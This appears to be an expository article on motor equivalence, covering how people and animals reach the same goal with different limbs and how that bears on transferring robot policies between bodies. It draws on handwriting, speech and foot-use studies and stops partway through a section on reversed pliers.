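# Goals that survive a change of body: motor equivalence in people and animals, and transfer between robots

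## Goals, bodies and the map between them

Motor equivalence is the capacity to reach the same outcome with different movements, muscles or limbs. Someone whose hands are full can open a door with an elbow, and the textbook example is signing one's name with a foot. Physiologists and psychologists have studied it in people and animals for about a century. Robot engineers now want a version of it, in which behaviour learned on one machine also works on another, because laboratories build arms, hands and legged machines in many shapes and collecting new training data for each one is slow and expensive.

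An *effector* is the part that acts on the world, such as a hand, a foot, a tool or a robot's gripper. An *embodiment* is everything about an agent's body that affects control: its shape, joints, mass, strength, sensors and command interface. A *policy* is the rule or network that turns observations into actions, and *zero-shot transfer* means running a policy on a new body with no training data from that body. Such transfer is puzzling because commands to muscles and motors suit only one body. A command that closes a hand, for example, does nothing useful when sent to a foot. Yet people change effectors all the time without relearning their goal.

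The American psychologist Karl Lashley used the puzzle to argue against the reflex theory of behaviour, which treated a habit as a fixed set of connections from sense organs to muscles. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, described rats that had learned a maze and ran it without error, but hardly ever with the same movements. A rat galloped through on one run and shuffled along sniffing on another, and a rat with an injured cerebellum might roll through. Lashley had also seen animals carry out a learned habit with limbs that had been paralysed throughout training, so the nerve paths to those limbs could not have been practised. Lashley called this the "equivalence of motor responses". *Systems view on spatial planning and perception based on invariants* traces the original meaning of "motor equivalence" to another psychologist, Donald Hebb.

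Lashley's further conclusion, that nerve cells do not have fixed, specialised jobs, doesn't follow. *Response Properties of Motor Equivalence Neurons of the Primate Premotor Cortex* describes cells, in a brain area that helps prepare movement, that fire before eye movements and also before hand movements. Such cells could encode where the eye or hand should go in the same form for both, which would make them specialised but not tied to one body part.

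The Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein approached the relation between goals and bodies through mechanics. A system's *degrees of freedom* are the independent quantities needed to fix its configuration. Lancaster University's *Degrees of freedom (or Bernstein’s) problem* counts seven in the joints of the human arm and 26 in its muscles, far more than most tasks need. The question of how the nervous system settles on one movement out of so many is still known as Bernstein's problem. In *On the Construction of Movement*, Bernstein (1946) held that a movement's make-up is "a function of both the task and its executor". For example, to cover ground quickly, a man runs or cycles, a horse gallops and a bird flies.

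### What the goal may depend on

Bernstein's pairing of task and executor suggests a way to write the problem down. Let the full state of a situation be a pair (w, b). The world part w holds the facts outside the agent that the task concerns, such as the ink on a page, the position of a cup or whether a door is open. The body part b holds the joint angles and muscle tensions, and also the fixed facts of build, such as the length of each limb. A goal is then a function G(w, b) that equals 1 for success and 0 for failure. The goal is *effector-invariant* if it depends on w alone:

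G(w, b) = G(w, b′) for every w and for all b and b′, including those of different bodies.

One can then drop b and write the goal as g(w). The variables in g, called *task coordinates*, describe the outcome in the world but not the joints and muscles that produced it.

The same test works for any *goal specification*, which is whatever defines success for the agent, whether a target, an instruction, a demonstration or a reward function. A *reward* is a number that scores states or actions, whereas a plain goal is only met or not met. A reward for the height of a cup passes the test, but a reward for the angle of an elbow fails it.

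Deciding what belongs in w and what belongs in b takes some judgement. Tools are hard to classify, and Bernstein remarked that a person who uses a tool out of long habit experiences it as an organic part of the body. A workable rule is to put into w whatever an inspector could still check if a different body had done the job. In handwriting, for example, the ink on the page goes into w and the writer's grip on the pen goes into b.

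Not every goal should survive a change of body. A dancer wants a particular posture, and a patient in physiotherapy wants the shoulder itself to move. Brain damage can impair a person's ability to carry out this sort of goal while sparing goals about objects. Bernstein cites a patient with brain damage who could not raise a hand on command but easily did so when asked to take off a hat, though both tasks required much the same arm movement. He proposed that a goal about an object engages a different level of the nervous system from a goal about a limb, and that the damage had spared only the level used for objects.

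A *constraint* rules out some states or actions however well they serve the goal. Some constraints are *protective limits*, which guard something outside the agent, such as a person's skin or an egg's shell. Others are *body limits*, which follow from the agent's build, such as its reach, its payload and the range of its joints. When the body changes, it matters whether an engineer has written a protective limit in terms of w or b. A limit on the pressure at the eggshell is in terms of w. A limit on the current in the gripper's motor may have the same effect on one machine, but it is in terms of b, and on a stronger gripper the same current can break the egg.

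An effector-invariant goal can transfer to a new body, but that body may be unable to meet it. To meet the goal, the body must have at least one state where g(w) = 1 in its *reachable set*, meaning all the outcomes it can bring about. The agent also needs a *body map*, which converts a goal in task coordinates into commands for its own body. In robotics the simplest body map is inverse kinematics, which turns a desired hand position into joint angles. *Calibration* means measuring or relearning the map after a change of body makes the old one inaccurate. Finally, the agent must be able to sense whether w has reached the goal. If success and failure produce the same sensor readings, it cannot know when to stop or what to correct.

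### One dot of ink, three arms

A flat arm with two joints is enough to show each of these conditions at work. Put the shoulder at the origin and a pen at the hand. Call the link lengths l₁ and l₂, let θ₁ be the angle of the upper arm from the x-axis, and let θ₂ be the further bend at the elbow. The pen is then at

x = l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)
y = l₁ sin θ₁ + l₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂).

The goal is a dot of ink at (0.40, 0.20) m, a point 0.447 m from the shoulder. To run the equations backwards, start with the elbow, which the law of cosines gives:

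cos θ₂ = (x² + y² − l₁² − l₂²) / (2 l₁ l₂).

Arm A has two links of 0.30 m, so cos θ₂ = (0.20 − 0.18) / 0.18 ≈ 0.111 and the elbow bends by 83.6°. The target lies 26.6° above the x-axis. At that elbow bend, the line from shoulder to pen is 41.8° from the upper arm, so the shoulder angle must be 26.6° − 41.8° = −15.2°. The same steps work for the other arms, assuming their joints turn freely.

| Arm | Links (m) | Distances within reach (m) | Shoulder and elbow angles for the dot | Pen position with A's angles (m) |
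|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0 to 0.60 | −15.2°, 83.6° | (0.40, 0.20) |
| B | 0.40 and 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.65 | −7.2°, 96.5° | (0.48, 0.13) |
| C | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0 to 0.40 | none | (0.27, 0.13) |

The goal transfers from arm A to arm B unchanged, but A's joint angles put B's pen about 11 cm from the target. Arm C is too short to reach the target. Stretched out straight towards the dot, it stops 4.7 cm short, and calibration can't fix that, so somebody has to move the paper or fit a longer pen. A longer arm can also miss points that a shorter one reaches. Because B's links differ in length, its hand can't get closer than 15 cm to its shoulder, so B can't reach a dot 10 cm from the shoulder, although A and C can.

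Suppose arm A had learned the task from its own successes, always with the elbow bent the same way. "Ink at (0.40, 0.20)" and "joints at −15.2° and 83.6°" would both fit every trial, so no amount of such data could show which was the goal. Arm A can also reach the dot with its elbow bent the other way (68.4° and −83.6°). One success in that posture, or one on arm B, would distinguish the two possible goals.

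The sensors matter just as much. Suppose arm B has sensors only in its joints, and its controller still holds A's link lengths. From A's angles, the controller computes a pen position of (0.40, 0.20) and registers success, although the pen is 11 cm from the target. If a camera is added above the paper, the controller can measure the size and direction of the miss before the pen comes down. Still using A's link lengths, it calculates the small joint changes that would cancel that miss on arm A. Making those changes on arm B reduces the miss from 11 cm to about 1.2 cm, and a second round reduces it to about 2 mm. The body map is wrong throughout, but it is good enough because the camera measures the error in task coordinates and the controller can repeat the correction. If one motor were wired backwards, however, the same loop could push the pen away from the target.

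Bernstein gave this kind of loop a central place, and Prilutsky and Zatsiorsky's review of his ideas lists "sensory corrections" among the main principles of movement control. Some recent evidence suggests that people also monitor their movements at the level of the task. In *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, Fasola, Betka and colleagues (2026) had participants do one reaching task in two ways, with a hand-held joystick and by leaning the whole body, while the visual feedback was either accurate or randomly deviated. They measured how large a deviation had to be before people noticed it. This threshold did not differ between hand and body in trials without a deviation, or in trials where compensating for the deviation also helped the reach. The result gives some support to the idea that all limbs share a general sense of the goal, though the finding itself is narrower.

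### Room for each body's own solution

An arm with two joints can reach a target with two coordinates only by bending its elbow one way or the other. A third joint allows more postures. If arm A has a hand 0.10 m long that turns at a wrist, with the pen at the fingertip, the fingertip can rest on the dot while the hand points in any direction. If the hand points along the x-axis, the shoulder and elbow are at −19.4° and 106.1°; if it points along the y-axis, they are at −32.6° and 93.2°. The arm can move smoothly from the first posture to the second while the pen stays where it is.

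This surplus of body variables over task variables is *redundancy*. With n joints and d task coordinates, there are usually n − d free dimensions. A small joint change Δθ moves the fingertip by J Δθ, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) lists how far each coordinate shifts per unit turn of each joint. Any change with J Δθ = 0 leaves the fingertip in place, so a goal in task coordinates does not constrain it, and each body can use this freedom differently. For a person pointing at a spot in space, *Learning and transfer of complex motor skills in virtual reality* counts seven joint variables against three for the target, which leaves four free. The same review points out that many real tasks also allow more than one outcome. A person asked to point at a line may choose any spot on the line, and then any of the postures that reach that spot.

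Everyday goals can often be met in even more ways, because they specify relations rather than measurements. In Bernstein's example, a cup needs a solid side, a solid bottom and a handle, but its height and width hardly matter. Far more states satisfy "the water is in the cup" than "the rim is at this point, tilted by this angle", and the more states satisfy a goal, the more likely it is that at least one is in a new body's reachable set.

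Bernstein's famous evidence that people use the slack was a blacksmith whose hammer followed a more repeatable path from stroke to stroke than his body did. Martin, Reimann and Schöner (2019), in *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance*, accept the idea but criticize the original report for aligning the strokes at their end instead of their start, and for directly comparing the scatter of a position in space with the scatter of a body configuration, which are different kinds of quantity. The modern method makes the whole comparison in joint space. Researchers record many repetitions of a movement and split the scatter of the joint angles into a part that leaves the hand where it is and a part that moves it. The first part is larger across many tasks and effectors, and often in patients too.

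*Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis* objects that results of this kind depend on the coordinates the analyst picks. An analyst can legitimately measure the elbow's angle from the upper arm or from the horizontal, but "perpendicular to the free direction" means something different in each case, so the sizes of the two parts change. The objection applies to inferring what the brain controls from the scatter. It doesn't affect the geometry, because the postures that put a fingertip on a dot are the same in any coordinates.

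When people's arms are pushed off course, they often finish the movement with a new combination of joint angles and still bring the hand to its target. To reproduce this in a computer model of the arm, Martin and colleagues had to feed the sensed posture back into the motor command, so that the command adjusted to the new posture wherever the difference did not affect the hand. A controller that restored the old posture would spend effort on a correction the goal does not require. This is partly why some researchers, as *Stability of movement by a multi-element system* recounts, now prefer to speak of the "bliss" of motor abundance, which Bernstein saw as a problem.

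Even when many movements can achieve the same goal, some suit a given body better than others. In 1923 Bernstein filmed two ways of striking with a hammer, one in a vertical plane and one with the upper arm swinging out to the side, and compared the final speed of the hammerhead. Biryukova and Sirotkina (2020), in *Forward to Bernstein*, report that the sideways stroke was faster, in part because it pulls along the line of the deltoid, the strongest muscle of the shoulder, while the vertical stroke relies on the weakest. Hammerhead speed is a task coordinate and could serve as a goal for any machine that can hold a hammer. The sideways swing suits the human shoulder, and a robot with equal motors at every joint would have no reason to copy it.

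Practice ties a skill more closely to the body that learned it. Lashley found no fixed movement in the rats' maze habit, but he made an exception for certain acts of skill, in which long practice does produce stereotyped movements. According to Bernstein, one arm can easily replace the other in simple movements through space, but a trained skill with objects does not usually pass easily from the practised hand to the unpractised one, even though the person knows exactly what the result should be.

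## Handwriting with other limbs and speech with a blocked jaw

Bernstein expected trained skills that involve an object, such as handwriting, to transfer badly to an unpractised limb. Yet textbooks use handwriting to show that skills transfer rather well. Much of the disagreement comes from whether people compare the finished writing or the movements that produced it. Writing done with different limbs can look like the work of one writer even when the pen movements were quite different.

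### The same letters from different limbs

The textbook example of motor equivalence rests mainly on two sets of handwriting samples. In *How We Control the Contraction of Our Muscles* (1972), the physiologist P. A. Merton compared a phrase written using the fingers and wrist to a version about ten times larger, written using the elbow and shoulder. Marc Raibert, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected five versions of the line "Able was I ere I saw Elba" from one person, written with the usual hand, with the same arm but the wrist immobilised, with the other hand, with the pen gripped in the teeth, and with the pen taped to a foot. The handwriting is recognisably the same in all five.

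Raibert, whose larger aim was to control a mechanical arm, proposed in *A Model for Motor Control and Learning* (1977) that a high-level process first describes the desired path in task coordinates, without considering the mechanics of any one limb. A low-level process then uses a body map specific to each limb to translate that description into motor commands. Psychologists were developing a similar idea, the *generalised motor program*, which is a stored plan for a whole class of movements. The plan has blanks for such things as size, speed and perhaps the limb, which the nervous system fills in at the time of moving.

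For about forty years, nobody tested Raibert's full set of limbs on a larger group. One of the researchers who eventually did had watched several hundred students try to write with foot and mouth, and none had come near the quality of Raibert's sample. Richard Schmidt, whose textbook reprinted the sample in edition after edition, answered a query by saying that "if people can't write with their feet, the world should know about it".

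Hughes, Beanland and colleagues (2020), in *Writing legibility of selected effectors*, asked 31 people aged 19 to 75 to write "Motor learning is fun" three times in each of five ways. They scored the most legible attempt from each set from 1 (at most 4 of the 18 letters legible) to 5 (17 or 18 letters). The usual hand averaged 5.00, the same hand with a stiffened wrist 4.96, the other hand 4.77, the mouth 3.61 and the foot 2.74. The foot score means that roughly half the letters were readable, and the scoring was generous because the scorers knew which letters to look for. Most of the mouth and foot samples were double or triple the normal size, with altered spacing. Age made no significant difference, which counts against the suggestion that only people raised on keyboards have lost the ability.

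Hughes and colleagues conclude that there is no generalised motor program for writing with different effectors, but their scores don't establish this. A person may write illegibly with a foot because they have no plan that the foot can use, or because they have a good plan but translate pen paths poorly into movements of the toes, ankle and hip. The most skilled writers in the group did keep the style and shape of their letters in all five conditions. The scores do show that not everyone can write well straight away with a limb they haven't written with before.

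Going further requires recording the movement as well as the ink. Wright (1990), in *Generalized Motor Programs*, compared the problem to detecting a forged signature. A forger can easily fool someone who glances at the outline, but has more trouble with an expert who studies each stroke, and the most trouble with a device that records the pen's speed. Wright had six right-handed students write their own short names and a brief equation on a digitising tablet, 20 times in each of three conditions: with the right hand at normal size, with the right arm at a larger size, and with the left hand at normal size.

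Comparing the shapes of two traces means first getting rid of differences in size, position and tilt. Suppose p₁ to pₙ are points along one trace and q₁ to qₙ are the matching points along another. The difference in shape is whatever remains after the best possible fit:

D = min Σ |pᵢ − (s R qᵢ + t)|²

The minimum is over all scale factors s, rotations R and shifts t. Statisticians call this Procrustes analysis. If D is zero, the traces have the same shape, even if one fills a blackboard and the other fits on a postage stamp.

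After this sort of alignment, the students' average traces looked very similar for all three effectors. The movement recordings were less similar, especially for the left hand. A "break" in the table is a dip in pen speed partway through what Wright had marked as a single stroke.

| Compared with the right hand at normal size | Right arm, writing large | Left hand, normal size |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the pen's path | about 2.5 times | no reliable difference |
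| Writing time | about 1.25 times | about 1.7 times |
| Peak speed | higher | lower |
| Extra breaks within strokes | 34% more for names (not reliable), 73% more for the equation | 258% more for names, 231% more for the equation |
| Scatter between repetitions, after rescaling | no reliable difference | clearly larger |

Personal style survived only in part. One student wrote the letter K with an ornate loop where the diagonals meet the upright. The loop was smaller when the student wrote with the right arm and largely disappeared with the left hand, though a reader would still recognise the letter as a K.

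In the comparison between hand and arm, the arm also wrote larger, so any difference in timing could come from the limb or from the size. To separate the two, Wright (1993), in *Evaluating the special role of time in the control of handwriting*, had 24 students write the string "eyleyl" at overlapping sizes, with targets of 1.0 to 2.5 cm for the hand and 1.5 to 6.4 cm for the arm. At equal sizes, neither limb was systematically faster; 15 students were quicker with the hand and 9 with the arm. Size had a small effect on both limbs. Strings 115% taller took 7% longer with the hand, and strings 250% taller took 19.4% longer with the arm. The extra time was spread fairly evenly over the string, so the relative timing of the strokes stayed about the same.

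In a second experiment, Wright gave four students target times and found that they could write the string in anything from 0.6 to 1.66 times their normal time without changing its shape or height. Hurrying made the shapes far more variable, but slowing down hardly did. People evidently have a preferred pace, but a letter's shape doesn't depend on it. Earlier theories had treated writing time as fixed because they assumed that the shape depends on the timing of the strokes.

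Castiello and Stelmach (1993), in *Generalized Representation of Handwriting*, studied a greater change of body in a man who wrote with a myoelectric arm, a motorised prosthesis controlled by the electrical activity of the wearer's remaining muscles. They found spatial similarities across familiar writing patterns, but movement characteristics differed between the dominant and non-dominant hands. They studied only one man and judged the similarities qualitatively. Still, a prosthesis has none of the small hand muscles that normally guide a pen, so a stored list of commands to those muscles couldn't have produced the resemblance.

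### A stored program or a shared picture

According to the theory of the generalised motor program, the resemblance arises because every limb runs the same plan. A simpler explanation is that people know what their own writing looks like and might copy that picture with any limb that can hold a pen. They would make a stroke, compare the result with the picture, and choose the next stroke, so no movement plan would have to pass between limbs. This is what Wright meant by "forgery".

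A limb that copies in this way should be slow and jerky and should build its letters from many small strokes. In Wright's data, the left hand fits this description fairly well, but the arm doesn't. Wright cautiously concluded that the two hands share "only the very highest and most abstract spatial representations" of the writing, while the dominant hand and arm share a more detailed plan.

The argument about the left hand is suggestive but not decisive, because an unpractised hand following the stored plan might also break up its strokes to keep each error small. Wright tested directly for visual copying by hiding the trace on half the trials, which caused no major disruption to left-handed writing. But the students could still see the hand and stylus, and even when the trace was visible they had to look up at a separate screen to see it. A limb could also copy a remembered shape by feel.

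A German academic known as KB provides a sharper test. He writes normally with his right hand, does almost everything else with his left, and has practised mirror-writing for more than 50 years. If both hands worked from a picture of the word, his left hand's ordinary forward writing should resemble his normal writing most. If the left hand instead repeats the right hand's movements, defined relative to the body, the word should come out reversed. English and German script moves the right hand away from the body's midline, and the same outward movement takes the left hand leftward.

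In *Mirror man*, McIntosh, De Lucia and Della Sala (2014) compared KB's writing formats by asking 20 people to rate the finished words (flipped to the normal orientation where necessary), by replaying the pen strokes, and by timing him. On all three measures, his left hand's mirror-writing came closest to his normal writing. Hiding the trace made no significant difference to his upright writing. He also did not seem to have a reversed picture to work from, since he read a normal 109-word abstract aloud in 38 seconds but managed only four words of a mirror-printed one, and got two wrong, before giving up. KB is only one man, and his decades of practice make him unusual. But the same pattern appeared in his upside-down writing, which he had practised much less, so practice at one favourite format is unlikely to explain it all.

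KB's case is hard to reconcile with the picture theory, and it also shows that sharing a plan between hands can produce the wrong result. The left hand faithfully reproduces the right hand's movements, so the word comes out backwards and most people can't read it. To write forwards, the left hand needs a plan that specifies the pen's path in space instead of the hand's movements.

Recent experiments suggest that people do learn paths at that level. In *Novel motor skills recruit visuomotor abstractions*, McDougle and Sun (2025) showed 30 people how to write unfamiliar symbols. Each participant copied a symbol once, practised it three times at rotations of 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and then copied the original again. The rotated symbols looked different and required different muscle commands, but after practising them participants copied the original faster and more accurately. Follow-up experiments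 with 200 people replicated the gain and ruled out visual familiarity and general motor practice as its causes.

*Motor abstraction training generalizes to the refinement of specific movement patterns*, a 2026 preprint, used the same kind of task in eight experiments. It reports that the learning needed neither visual feedback nor visual imagery, and that it was sensitive to the order of the movement, which a static picture doesn't have. These results make it less likely that people were just rotating a picture in their heads. Rotated practice also helped about as much as practice on the symbol itself. All this is good evidence for an abstract path, but rotating a symbol is a milder change than writing with a foot.

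In *A blueprint for movement*, Rijntjes and colleagues (1999) scanned people's brains as they signed their names with the dominant index finger and with the big toe on the same side. According to *Action Observation and Effector Independency* (Betti, Deceuninck and colleagues, 2019), signing with the foot activated movement areas associated with the hand, including premotor cortex. This fits a stored movement plan better than a purely visual memory, but it isn't conclusive, because the same areas might be turning a visual memory into strokes for either limb.

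Studies of letter size have a similar limit. Separating a letter's shape from its size is part of what a generalised program must do, but changing the size is not the same as changing the limb that writes the letter. Kadmon Harpaz and Flash (2018), in *Handwriting and the Control of Movements*, describe scanning people while they wrote the letters a, s and n at two sizes, and suggest that one mechanism may generate a letter's shape and another its size. Vinci-Booher (2016) notes that this work found activity patterns specific to each letter in the left primary motor cortex.

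The evidence therefore suggests that some pairs of limbs share more of the plan for writing than others. The arm seems to share a fairly detailed plan with the practised hand. The unpractised hand may share little more than the intended shape, and for most people's feet, even that is hard to show from the writing alone.

### Vowels with the jaw or lips held in place

The jaw, tongue and lips can compensate for one another in producing a speech sound, because all three affect the shape of the tube formed by the throat and mouth. The tube's resonances, called *formants*, largely determine which vowel a listener hears.

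Lindblom, Lubker and Gay (1979) had speakers produce vowels with a bite block between their teeth, which held the jaw at an unnatural opening. The jaw is normally almost closed for a vowel like "ee". With the jaw open, the usual tongue movement would leave the tongue too far from the palate and spoil the vowel. The speakers still produced formants close to their normal ones from the first pulse of the vocal cords, before they could have heard the vowel and corrected it.

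The speakers' body map must already have taken the blocked jaw into account, whereas the camera above the paper had to measure a miss before the controller could reduce it. We can write the command to the tongue as u = M(g, b), where M is the body map, g is the intended vowel, and b includes the felt position of the jaw. When the block changes b, the map returns a different command for the same g.

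The result fits a goal defined by either sound or the shape of the vocal tract, since raising the tongue can restore both the usual formants and the usual narrowing at the palate. Telling these goals apart requires a disturbance that the speaker can't undo where it occurs.

Savariaux, Perrier and Orliaguet (1995) used one. They put a tube 20 mm across between the lips of 11 French speakers and asked for the vowel in "ou", which normally needs a small, rounded lip opening. A simple model of a cavity with a neck shows the difficulty. Its resonance is

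f = (c / 2π) √(A / (L V)),

where c is the speed of sound, A and L are the area and length of the opening, and V is the volume of the cavity behind it. The tube holds A at about 3.1 cm², which pushes the resonance up. The speaker can bring it down again by enlarging V, which means moving the tongue's narrowing back towards the throat.

None of the speakers compensated fully on the first attempt. After 20 attempts, one had done so by moving the tongue back in this way, six had compensated partly, and four had not compensated. The speaker who succeeded gave up the normal shape of the vocal tract to keep the formants, as expected if the goal is defined by sound. The four who did not adapt may have had a goal tied to the usual shape, or they may have heard the error without knowing which movement would remove it. The vowel was within the reachable set for at least one speaker, so the tube had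 not made the task impossible in general. A poor body map is the more natural explanation for most of the failures.

In a follow-up by Savariaux and colleagues (1999), listeners judged the recordings. Three speakers had produced a good "ou" without the large tongue movement, through smaller changes in the formants and in the pitch of the voice. The speaker who had preserved the two formants did not get a high rating, although the vowel kept its identity. The goal was indeed defined by sound, but the two formants alone were not quite the right task coordinates, and an experimenter who picks the wrong coordinates can count a success as a failure.

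### What practice adds

Experience is a likely reason why speakers cope so much better with a blocked jaw than with lips that can't round. People talk while chewing or with something between their teeth, and even in ordinary speech the jaw's position varies with the neighbouring sounds. They have therefore had years to learn how the tongue can make up for the jaw, but hardly anyone has had reason to learn how to use it to make up for the lips.

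The same reasoning applies to the foot. Hughes and colleagues point to the Irish writer and painter Christy Brown, who had cerebral palsy and worked with his left foot, and to a man paralysed from the neck down who reached master level in calligraphy after 25 years of holding the brush in his mouth. Feet and mouths can evidently produce fine writing, but the 31 volunteers lacked a calibrated map, and three attempts at a sentence were too few to develop one.

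Practice may also affect how much of a movement plan two limbs share. If the arm repeats the hand's pattern of speeds, stretched in time and scaled up, the path should lengthen by the increase in duration multiplied by the increase in peak speed. For the students' names, Wright found that duration increased by a factor of 1.26 and peak speed by 1.75, which predicts a path 2.20 times as long, close to the measured 2.24. For the equation, the factors were 1.24 and 1.92, which predict 2.38, but the measured increase was 2.71. The students had written their names far more often than the equation, so heavy practice may have built a single detailed plan that the arm could use too. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had six students and did not compare the speed curves directly.

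Some of what people learn through practice appears to be specific to the limb they practised with. Horovitz, Gallea and colleagues (2013), in *Functional Anatomy of Writing with the Dominant Hand*, scanned 13 right-handed people as they wrote, zigzagged and tapped with the right hand, the left hand and the right foot. Some brain areas were active during writing with any of the three. But writing with the right hand produced stronger activity than every other task in several regions, including parts of the left premotor and parietal cortex and the right cerebellum. Effort is a poor explanation, because writing with the right hand was among the easiest tasks for them. Writer's cramp supports the same conclusion, because people with it lose the ability to write with their dominant hand but can still use that hand for other things and write with another limb.

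## Grasping with the feet or with a tool instead of the hand

Brain scans of people writing with a foot are hard to interpret. Someone who has always written with a hand may imagine the hand making the letters while the foot moves, and imagining a movement activates many of the same brain areas as making it. Activity that seems common to hand and foot movements could therefore come from imagining the hand. Studies of people who were born without hands and use their feet for everyday tasks can avoid this problem, because these people have no hand movements of their own to imagine.

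### People born without hands

In *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands*, Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues (2020) scanned four people born with absent or severely shortened arms. All four did everyday tasks skilfully with their feet, and none had ever felt a phantom limb. The control group had nine people with typical bodies, but technical problems left usable data from only seven. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

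A small foam bar stood about 30 cm in front of each participant's hands or feet. A recorded voice named a side and an action, such as "right reach", and the participant made that movement four times, following a metronome. Reaching meant touching the bar with the tips of the fingers or toes, and grasping meant holding it between the thumb and index finger or between the first two toes. Participants could not see the bar or the moving limb. The main comparison was between the controls' right hands and the right feet of the people born without hands.

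For each brain area, let A(a, l) be the average activity during action a with limb l, and let

D(l) = A(reach, l) − A(grasp, l).

If an area responds to the type of action regardless of which limb performs it, D(hand) and D(foot) should have the same sign and a similar size. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether the average of the two differed from zero and whether they differed from each other. In an area tied to one limb, hand and foot movements should produce different activity whichever action the person performs.

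For both hands and feet, reaching produced more activity than grasping in a wide network of brain areas. These included premotor cortex and the supplementary motor areas, which help plan movements, several parts of parietal cortex, which relates the senses to movement, and parts of the cerebellum and basal ganglia. Activity in primary sensorimotor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles and receives touch signals from the skin, depended instead on which limb moved. Its hand region was more active when the controls moved their hands, and its foot region was more active when the other group moved their feet. In the left dorsal (upper) premotor cortex, activity depended on the limb at the back and increasingly on the action towards the front.

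D(hand) and D(foot) did not differ significantly anywhere, but with only four people in one group, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The controls could also account for most of the average of the two. That is less likely because Liu and colleagues found the same preference when they analysed each of the four people separately, and because the controls' feet produced a difference between reaching and grasping in several of the same areas.

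Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that learns to distinguish two conditions by the fine pattern of activity within a brain area. It could distinguish foot reaches from foot grasps in the premotor and parietal areas where activity differs between reaching and grasping with the hand, and even in the hand region of primary sensorimotor cortex. They trained and tested it only on foot movements, so the result doesn't show that foot and hand grasps produce similar patterns.

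Reaching and grasping evolved long ago, whereas people have to learn to use a fork or a hammer. According to one prominent theory, the left parietal cortex stores programs for how the hand works with each tool, such as a power grip and a broad swing for a hammer. *Tool Use and Generalized Motor Programs* argues that this theory does not readily explain how people born without arms use many tools with their feet.

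Florencia Martinez Addiego, Yuqi Liu and colleagues scanned people born without hands as they used tools with their feet. Georgetown University's *Does Your Brain Respond to What You Are Doing* (2025) reports that areas typically active when people use tools with their hands were active in these people too. In control participants, brain activity showed the same preference for the type of action whether they used their hands or feet. Primary motor cortex, however, had not reorganised for tool use with the feet, even in people who had used tools that way all their lives. This would be expected if primary motor cortex lies near the end of the body map, where a goal has already become commands for particular muscles.

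Other evidence suggests that primary cortex does change somewhat. *The importance of brain mapping for rehabilitation in birth nonprogressive neuromuscular diseases* describes a study in which Stoeckel and colleagues examined skilled foot users with fMRI and magnetic stimulation of the brain, and found a second representation of the foot that overlapped the hand area of primary motor cortex. In *Organized Toe Maps in Extreme Foot Users*, Dempsey-Jones, Wesselink and colleagues (2019) scanned two professional foot artists at a resolution of 1 mm and found an orderly map of separate toes that resembled the usual map of the fingers. Researchers had previously found such toe maps only in other primates.

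These findings are easier to reconcile if overall activity is considered separately from its fine pattern. The missing hand's brain area may respond so weakly to the foot that its average activity looks unchanged, while the fine pattern still carries some information about what the foot is doing. The change might also depend on how much a person uses their feet, but this is hard to tell from two artists in one study and four people in another.

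### Hand, foot and eye aimed at a target

If hand and foot share part of a plan, some of it should be visible in how they move. Liu, Caracoglia and colleagues (2022), in *Are reaching and grasping effector-independent?*, recorded people with typical bodies who had almost no experience of grasping with a foot. Fourteen people reached for a block with the right hand and the right foot. Twelve of them also grasped blocks 5, 10 and 15 mm wide, but the other two couldn't because they were unable to separate their toes.

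| Average time (milliseconds) | Reach, hand | Reach, foot | Grasp, hand | Grasp, foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole movement | 1,050 | 1,160 | 1,090 | 1,580 |
| Start to peak speed | 310 | 321 | 316 | 320 |
| Peak speed to hardest braking | 335 | 289 | 255 | 398 |
| Hardest braking to end | 403 | 567 | 530 | 955 |

The hand and foot took almost the same time to reach peak speed, but the foot was slower after that. Earlier work suggests that people plan the first part of a reach before it starts and steer the last part using feedback, so this pattern fits a shared plan followed by clumsier steering with the foot. The statistical support is modest, because the acceleration times were only about three to four times as likely if the limbs did not differ as if they did. A simpler explanation is that two limbs moving smoothly to a nearby target at a comfortable pace might take similar times to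 speed up even if each had its own plan.

When people reach to grasp an object, their fingers first open wider than the object and then close, and they open wider for larger objects. When people grasped with a foot, their toes did the same, but less precisely. For each extra millimetre of block width, the hand's widest opening grew by 0.81 mm and the foot's by 0.30 mm. Part of that difference is physical, because the toes could spread to only 44.8 mm on average, against 143.2 mm for the thumb and index finger. The toes opened about as far as they could for every block, so even a perfectly good plan for adjusting the grip could have changed their opening only slightly.

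Heed, Leone and colleagues (2016), in *Functional versus effector-specific organization of the human posterior parietal cortex*, used repetition suppression to look for neurons shared by the hand and foot. Neurons usually respond less when the feature they respond to is repeated. If an area contained separate neurons for each limb, planning a hand movement should produce less activity after another hand movement than after a foot movement. Activity should be the same in both cases if the same neurons served both limbs.

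Participants lay in the dark and pointed to remembered positions with the right index finger, the right big toe or the eyes. The analysis included the 16 of 23 people who made few enough errors. Towards the back of parietal cortex, one region was active for all three effectors and showed no significant suppression for any of them. Farther forward, a region appeared to serve the hand and foot but not the eyes. Its activity was lower when a limb movement followed one by the same limb than when it followed an eye movement, but whether a hand movement followed a hand or a foot movement made no difference. A hand-specific region and a foot-specific region lay directly beside this shared region.

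The region farther forward provides better evidence, because the method was shown to work there. The conclusion about the region towards the back rests on finding no effect, and effects in such experiments are typically small. An earlier analysis of the same scans found patterns that differed between effectors in many parietal regions. A neuron that responds only to where the target appeared would also respond equally before a movement of the hand, foot or eye.

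Heed and colleagues also examined which brain areas' activity rose and fell together. Activity in the region shared by hand and foot was correlated with activity in hand-specific areas during hand trials and with activity in foot-specific areas during foot trials. This is roughly what we would expect if the brain sent one target to the body map of whichever limb it needed, although correlated activity can't show which area influenced which.

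### Pliers that close when the hand opens

With ordinary pliers, closing the hand closes the tips, so a neuron that is active whenever the pliers grip something could be responding either to the grip or to the movement of the fingers. Umiltà and colleagues (2008) separated the two by training macaque monkeys to use reversed pliers as well. Let f be the gap between the fingers and p the gap between the tips. For some positive constants k and c,

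ordinary pliers: p = k f
reversed pliers: p = c − k f.

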